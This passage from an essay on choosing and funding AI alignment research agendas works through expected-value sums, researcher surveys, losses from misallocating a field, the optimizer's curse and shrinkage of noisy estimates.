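| Harder-case methods' effect if alignment is intermediate | 60 | 42 | Current methods |
| Credence in the hard scenario | 20% | 30% | Theory |
| Credence in the easy scenario | 50% | 76% | Current methods |

The credence rows assume that the other two credences keep their ratio, which matters a little. Theory overtakes methods for harder cases at a 27.5% credence in the hard scenario if all the extra credence comes from the intermediate scenario, and at 34% if it all comes from the easy one. A person with one third in each scenario would still prefer methods for harder cases, by 25 microdooms to 23.3, because the intermediate scenario has gained credence too.

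These break-even points are all close to the original guesses, so the ranking in the example is fragile. Two well-informed people could easily differ by a factor of 1.6 about theory's effect in the hard scenario, and raising the probability that alignment is hard from 20% to 30% isn't a large change either. The leading agenda's own effects in the easy and hard scenarios hardly matter to the ranking. If both were zero, it would still lead by 18 microdooms to 17, so lowering those estimates wouldn't change which agenda to choose.

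Near the break-even point, a small change in the guessed effects can reverse the ranking of the two agendas, but choosing the wrong one loses very little. If theory's effect in the hard scenario is 120 microdooms, theory's expected value is 27, and choosing methods for harder cases gives up 4.5. If the effect is 600, that choice gives up about 100. The decision therefore depends on how likely the large errors are, and we can't learn that from the break-even point alone.

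The answer also depends on whether the guess of 60 is a mean or a median. The sum uses the mean effect, but a person who guesses 60 often means that the true effect is as likely to be several times higher as several times lower. If they give equal probability to 6, 60 and 600, the mean is 222, which makes theory worth 47 microdooms and puts it well ahead. If every effect in the table had the same proportional spread, all three totals would rise by the same factor of 3.7 and the order would not change. A speculative agenda gains on the others only if its effects are more uncertain than theirs. That extra uncertainty is a reason for suspicion as well as optimism, as the discussion of noisy estimates below explains.

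### Asking researchers for the numbers

Cotton-Barratt tried to get such numbers from people in 2015. His report on allocating work across time compares two cases: AI at roughly human level arriving within 20 years, and AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The cases differ in timing rather than difficulty, but the calculation is the same. He multiplies the probability of facing each problem by the chance that one more unit of work solves it.

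With logarithmic returns, the value of early-AI work relative to late-AI work is the product of three ratios. The first is how likely early AI is compared with late AI. The second is how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with late AI, since people can see near-term needs more clearly. The third is how much total work the late problem will get compared with the early one, since more total work makes each unit less valuable.

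Eight researchers at his institute estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other quantities without one.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

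Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, work on early AI is about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the median respondent thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

This first model assumes that work done now has no influence on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubts that, so a second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that work attracts more work. The total work on each problem grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline. Because the boost grows in proportion to the total, the large amount of future work on the late problem no longer reduces the value of adding to it today. The amount of work done so far matters instead, and the medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This reverses the first model's answer, making late-AI work about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt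 built the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between.

The individual answers differ far more than the two models do. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, which favours late-AI work by about 8 to 1. Multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably no respondent gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, so this range exaggerates the disagreement between respondents, but it does show how widely the result can vary with the inputs.

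In the first model, most of the range comes from the effects. If we keep the other ratios at their medians and vary only the probabilities, the result runs from 2.6 to 26, and everyone should favour early AI. If we instead keep the probability at its median and vary the relevance and the total work, the result runs from 0.15 to 20. Pairing each of the five relevance answers with each of the five answers about total work favours early AI in 19 cases out of 25. So only the disagreement about effects could have changed the decision. In the second model, either disagreement is enough to reverse the result.

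The sample is too small to establish that early-AI work was three times as valuable. Replacing the middle answer about total work with the answer on either side of it, 5 or 20, would change the 3.3 to 1.7 or 6.6. The respondents also worked at one institute and probably shared many assumptions, so a wider group might have disagreed more. Even so, people who knew the subject and were answering the same question differed by a factor of 20 on a single input. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that better estimates of the inputs would be worth having, since swapping one person's numbers for another's might reverse the answer. He adds that the result depends quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

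Each of these answers is a ratio, so their average depends on which quantity is the denominator. The five answers about total work have a mean of 13.3, which gives late AI 13.3 times as much work as early AI. Averaging their reciprocals instead gives early AI 22% as much work as late AI, which makes the ratio 4.6. The median of an odd number of answers doesn't have this problem. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives a more extreme case, in which a $10,000 project is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. On average it saves 100, at $100 each, but the average of the three possible costs per life is about $3,400. Cotton-Barratt warns in a footnote that we should compare expected values instead of taking the expected value of their ratio.

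More recently, for the Forethought note on timelines, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill separately estimated how good the future would be without an AI takeover. If full automation of AI research arrives by 2027, Taylor's score was 0.21 and MacAskill's was 0.044, almost a fivefold difference. But the ratios of their 2035 scores to their 2027 scores, which are the source of the 30 to 50% mentioned earlier, were much closer, at 1.29 and 1.54. Two people can likewise disagree widely about how many microdooms a researcher averts and still agree about what the researcher should work on. Taylor and MacAskill's agreement may be partly luck, since according to the note, a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on another day, could have put 2027 ahead.

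For its 2025 *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had a larger group of 53 specialists rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability, with each person rating only some of them. *Expert Survey* multiplies the two scores, for a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Eight areas scored high on importance but looked intractable for a two-year, $10 million project. The survey helps identify promising areas, but it can't fill in an agenda table because it doesn't cover how the ratings would change if alignment were easy or hard. Scores out of 5 also compress large differences, so they can't show that one area is a hundred times as tractable as another.

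### What a wrong division costs

A funder who divides a whole field among agendas can hedge, unlike a researcher who picks one. If returns are logarithmic, an exact formula gives how much value a bad division loses.

Let q_i be the ideal share of the field for scenario i, which is proportional to the credence times the value of a doubling there, and let a_i be the actual share. With logarithmic returns the chance of success is a constant plus K × Σ q_i × ln(a_i × X), where X is the size of the field and K sets how much a doubling of the whole field is worth. Subtracting the actual result from the ideal one leaves K times

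**loss = Σ q_i × ln(q_i / a_i)**

The loss is zero when the shares are ideal and positive otherwise. It is easiest to understand as an equivalent cut in the number of researchers. Shrinking the whole field by a fraction L lowers the sum by −ln(1 − L), so a given loss is equivalent to removing a fraction 1 − e^(−loss) of the field.

Take the example's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose a doubling of researchers is worth five times as much in the intermediate scenario as in the easy one, and two and a half times as much in the hard one. The ideal shares are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Credence weighting gives

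**0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.23**

which is equivalent to losing 21% of the field. A thousand researchers divided by credence would achieve what 792 well-placed ones could.

Now suppose the funder moves the shares away from the credences but has the effects backwards, believing that a doubling is worth five times as much in the easy scenario as in the intermediate one. They would choose shares of about 0.76, 0.09 and 0.15. The loss is 0.92, which is equivalent to losing 60% of the field and far larger than the loss from ignoring the effects.

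Small mistakes in dividing the field do little harm by comparison. Moving 5% of the field from the intermediate scenario to the easy one wastes less than 1% of the field, and moving 10% wastes about 3%. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so a division that is about right doesn't need fine-tuning.

The funder doesn't know whether the guess is right. The next table compares three divisions for a funder who thinks the intermediate scenario has the larger effect but might have the two effects reversed.

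| Easy, intermediate and hard shares | Field wasted if the guess is right | Field wasted if it is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (the credences) | 21% | 15% |
| 40%, 42%, 18% | 9% | 27% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% (the guess) | 0% | 55% |

Following the guess fully beats credence weighting only if the guess has more than about a 78% chance of being right. The funder can also compromise between the two. With logarithmic returns, the best division uses the average of the effects that the funder considers possible. For a funder who is 70% sure of the guess, that division is the middle row. For one who is 50% sure, the best shares are 52%, 31% and 17%, almost the same as the credences.

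Credence weighting also limits the damage in the worst case. If only work on the hard scenario turns out to matter, credence weighting still puts 20% of the field there and so wastes at most 80%. Shares based on guessed effects have no such limit, so someone who gives a scenario 1% of the field because its effect looks tiny will waste 99% if only work on that scenario mattered. Credence weighting gives little protection to scenarios with very low credences, such as the easy scenario for the pessimist who gives it 2%.

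All this favours staying near the credences when the funder has little evidence about the effects, or only one person's guesses, but not when the direction of a difference is reasonably certain. The number of people working on each scenario, for instance, can be counted, and a funder who knows that a scenario is crowded shouldn't hire more people for it merely because the value of a doubling is uncertain. If a doubling is worth 100 times as much in the intermediate scenario as in the other two, credence weighting wastes 66% of the field, which is worse than the reversed guess in the first example.

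The formula also depends on logarithmic returns, so it can't be used for scenarios that need a minimum number of people, and it isn't relevant to one researcher's choice of agenda.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

People who estimate the value of several agendas usually pick the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that they should expect that agenda to be worth less than they estimated, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.

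When three options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The excess shrinks as the options become more different, because the best one then wins on merit. The original paper understated how slowly this happens, owing to a mistake in a simulation, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right figures for three options:

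| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard deviations of the error | Expected overestimate of the chosen option, in the same unit | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the agenda table, the leader's 22.5 microdooms are 4.3 above the average of the three totals. If the agendas were equally good and each total had an error with a standard deviation of 5 microdooms, chance alone would, on average, put the leader about that far above the average of the three. The real errors are probably larger, given how people arrive at these numbers. The problem is worse in a ranking of 105 research areas like the one from IAPS. Even if every area were equally promising, the top one would appear better than it was by about two and a half times the standard deviation of the error.

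When all the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it is not as good as it looks. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first is labelled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine could each be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine, so the box labelled 60 holds fewer coins than the one labelled 50.

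titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates the effect for charities, comparing 15 well-studied projects with 15 speculative ones. The true benefits come from the same distribution for both groups, but the estimation errors are four times as large for the speculative group. A speculative project has the highest estimate 93% of the time, and in most of those cases a well-studied project is actually better. Choosing the best of the well-studied projects saves nearly twice as many lives as choosing the project with the highest estimate overall.

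Researchers improving current alignment methods can measure how often a model misbehaves before and after a change, but estimates of the value of foundational theory depend on a series of guesses about systems that don't exist. If revising a few of those guesses made theory look more valuable than current methods, its lead would deserve more suspicion than an equal lead for current methods.

### Shrinking the estimates

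The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is how good one would expect such an option to be before evaluating it. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, illustrates this with ratings. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with 3 reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, in effect adds ten average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

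For estimates without a count of reviews, Smith and Winkler's formula uses how spread out the true values and the errors are. If both have normal distributions,

**adjusted estimate = weight × estimate + (1 − weight) × prior mean**

**weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)**

An estimate gets a weight of 0.8 when its errors are half as spread out as the true values, and 0.2 when they are twice as spread out. When the errors are ten times as spread out, the weight is about 0.01, so the estimate should barely affect anyone's opinion.

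To apply this adjustment to the agendas, suppose that a typical agenda averts 15 microdooms and that true values have a standard deviation of 5. The estimate for harder-case methods has an error of 2.5 microdooms, and the estimate for theory has an error of 10. If someone then doubles their guess of theory's effect in the hard scenario to 120 microdooms, theory's total rises to 27, which is past the break-even point. After the adjustment, however, harder-case methods are worth 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 15, or 21 microdooms, and theory is worth 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 15, or 17.4, so theory is behind again. To lead, theory would need an estimated effect of more than 210 microdooms in the hard scenario, over twice the earlier break-even of 97.5.

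One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that the adjustment only replaces one set of estimates with another, which must suffer from the same optimizer's curse. Another replied by quoting Smith and Winkler, who explain that the original estimates are right on average for a given true value, but the person choosing knows only the estimates. Once adjusted, the figures are right on average given those estimates, so choosing the option with the highest adjusted figure does not lead to disappointment on average. This works only if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right.

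That condition is hard to meet. GiveWell admits that it isn't clear what the prior for a charity should be, since the relevant average could be of similar charities, all health charities or all attempts to do good. The weight given to the prior matters too. BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site reduced it. For alignment, the prior might come from the average agenda, the average research career or the average attempt to avert a disaster, and nobody has measured any of these in microdooms. A company with a long record of past trials can estimate the prior from its own data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for experiments at Meta, and varies the shrinkage from one experiment to the next. Alignment research has no comparable record of predicted and actual effects on the risk of catastrophe.

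The assumed shape of the distributions matters most for very large estimates. Suppose the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 10 microdooms, and somebody estimates 290 with an error just as large as the estimate. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted figure is 10.3 microdooms, so the estimate barely changes the prior. GiveWell considers this an advantage. It argues that when the error grows with the claim, a more extravagant claim should count for less, which protects people from anyone who promises an enormous benefit with no evidence. But GiveWell also allows for distributions that are normal on a logarithmic scale. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain on that scale, the adjusted figure is the geometric mean of 10 and 290, or 54 microdooms, about five times as much. The logarithmic version seems more suitable for alignment if a few people and ideas account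 for most of the progress, though that is also a guess.

The correction should be smaller when the errors are correlated. If every total in the agenda table is too high because someone overestimated how much any research can reduce the risk, the ranking doesn't change, and shrinking the totals as though their errors were independent would overcorrect. Applying a prior to an estimate that already includes one would also overcorrect. Someone who gave equal probability to effects of 6, 60 and 600 microdooms after considering how rarely speculative research succeeds has already used their prior, so the mean of 222 needs no further reduction. If those three numbers only describe how rough the calculation was, the mean still needs to be adjusted for the prior. GiveWell's estimates for deworming charities already include such a correction, according to titotal. GiveWell multiplies the benefit found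 in a study by 0.13 because the evidence rests almost entirely on one experiment.

How much correction is worthwhile also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best method depends on whether the aim is an accurate value for the winner, accurate values overall or the least regret about the choice. A funder who wants to predict what a chosen agenda will achieve has to shrink the estimate for that agenda even if all the estimates are equally noisy. A researcher deciding between agendas needs to correct only for differences in reliability, because shrinking every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking.

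### Refusing to guess

The guessed effects can be wrong in many ways, but leaving them out and relying on credences or judgement does not avoid the problem. A gut feeling about which agenda is best is also a noisy estimate, and titotal expects relying on it to make the optimiser's curse worse. Coverage Critic (2019) also finds uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation in informal thinking about which groups to fund.

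A funder who leaves out the effects is still making a guess about them. One who divides researchers by credence acts as if a doubling were worth the same in every scenario, and one who picks an agenda for the most likely scenario acts as if effects didn't vary. 80,000 Hours' *Estimation is the best we have*, by Katja Grace, argues that if the whole point of an activity is to increase some quantity, people can't do better by ignoring that quantity because it is hard to measure. Grace imagines a chief executive who tells shareholders that nobody can know exactly which actions will raise the company's value, and so proposes to make sure meetings end on time instead. On this argument, anyone who expects a rule that avoids estimation to do better must already have a better way of estimating.

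Equal effects are an assumption, as Grace rightly says, but they may be a sensible place to start. They are roughly what a person should assume before learning anything that distinguishes the scenarios, so the funder can use them as a prior and shrink the guesses towards them. In the earlier example, the funder guessed that a doubling was worth 1, 5 and 2.5 units in the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios. Shrinking those guesses halfway towards equality on a logarithmic scale gives 1, 2.2 and 1.6, and divides 1,000 researchers into about 336, 451 and 213. If the original guesses were right, this division wastes 5% of the field, compared with 21% under credence weighting. If they were backwards, it wastes 34%, compared with 15% under credence weighting.
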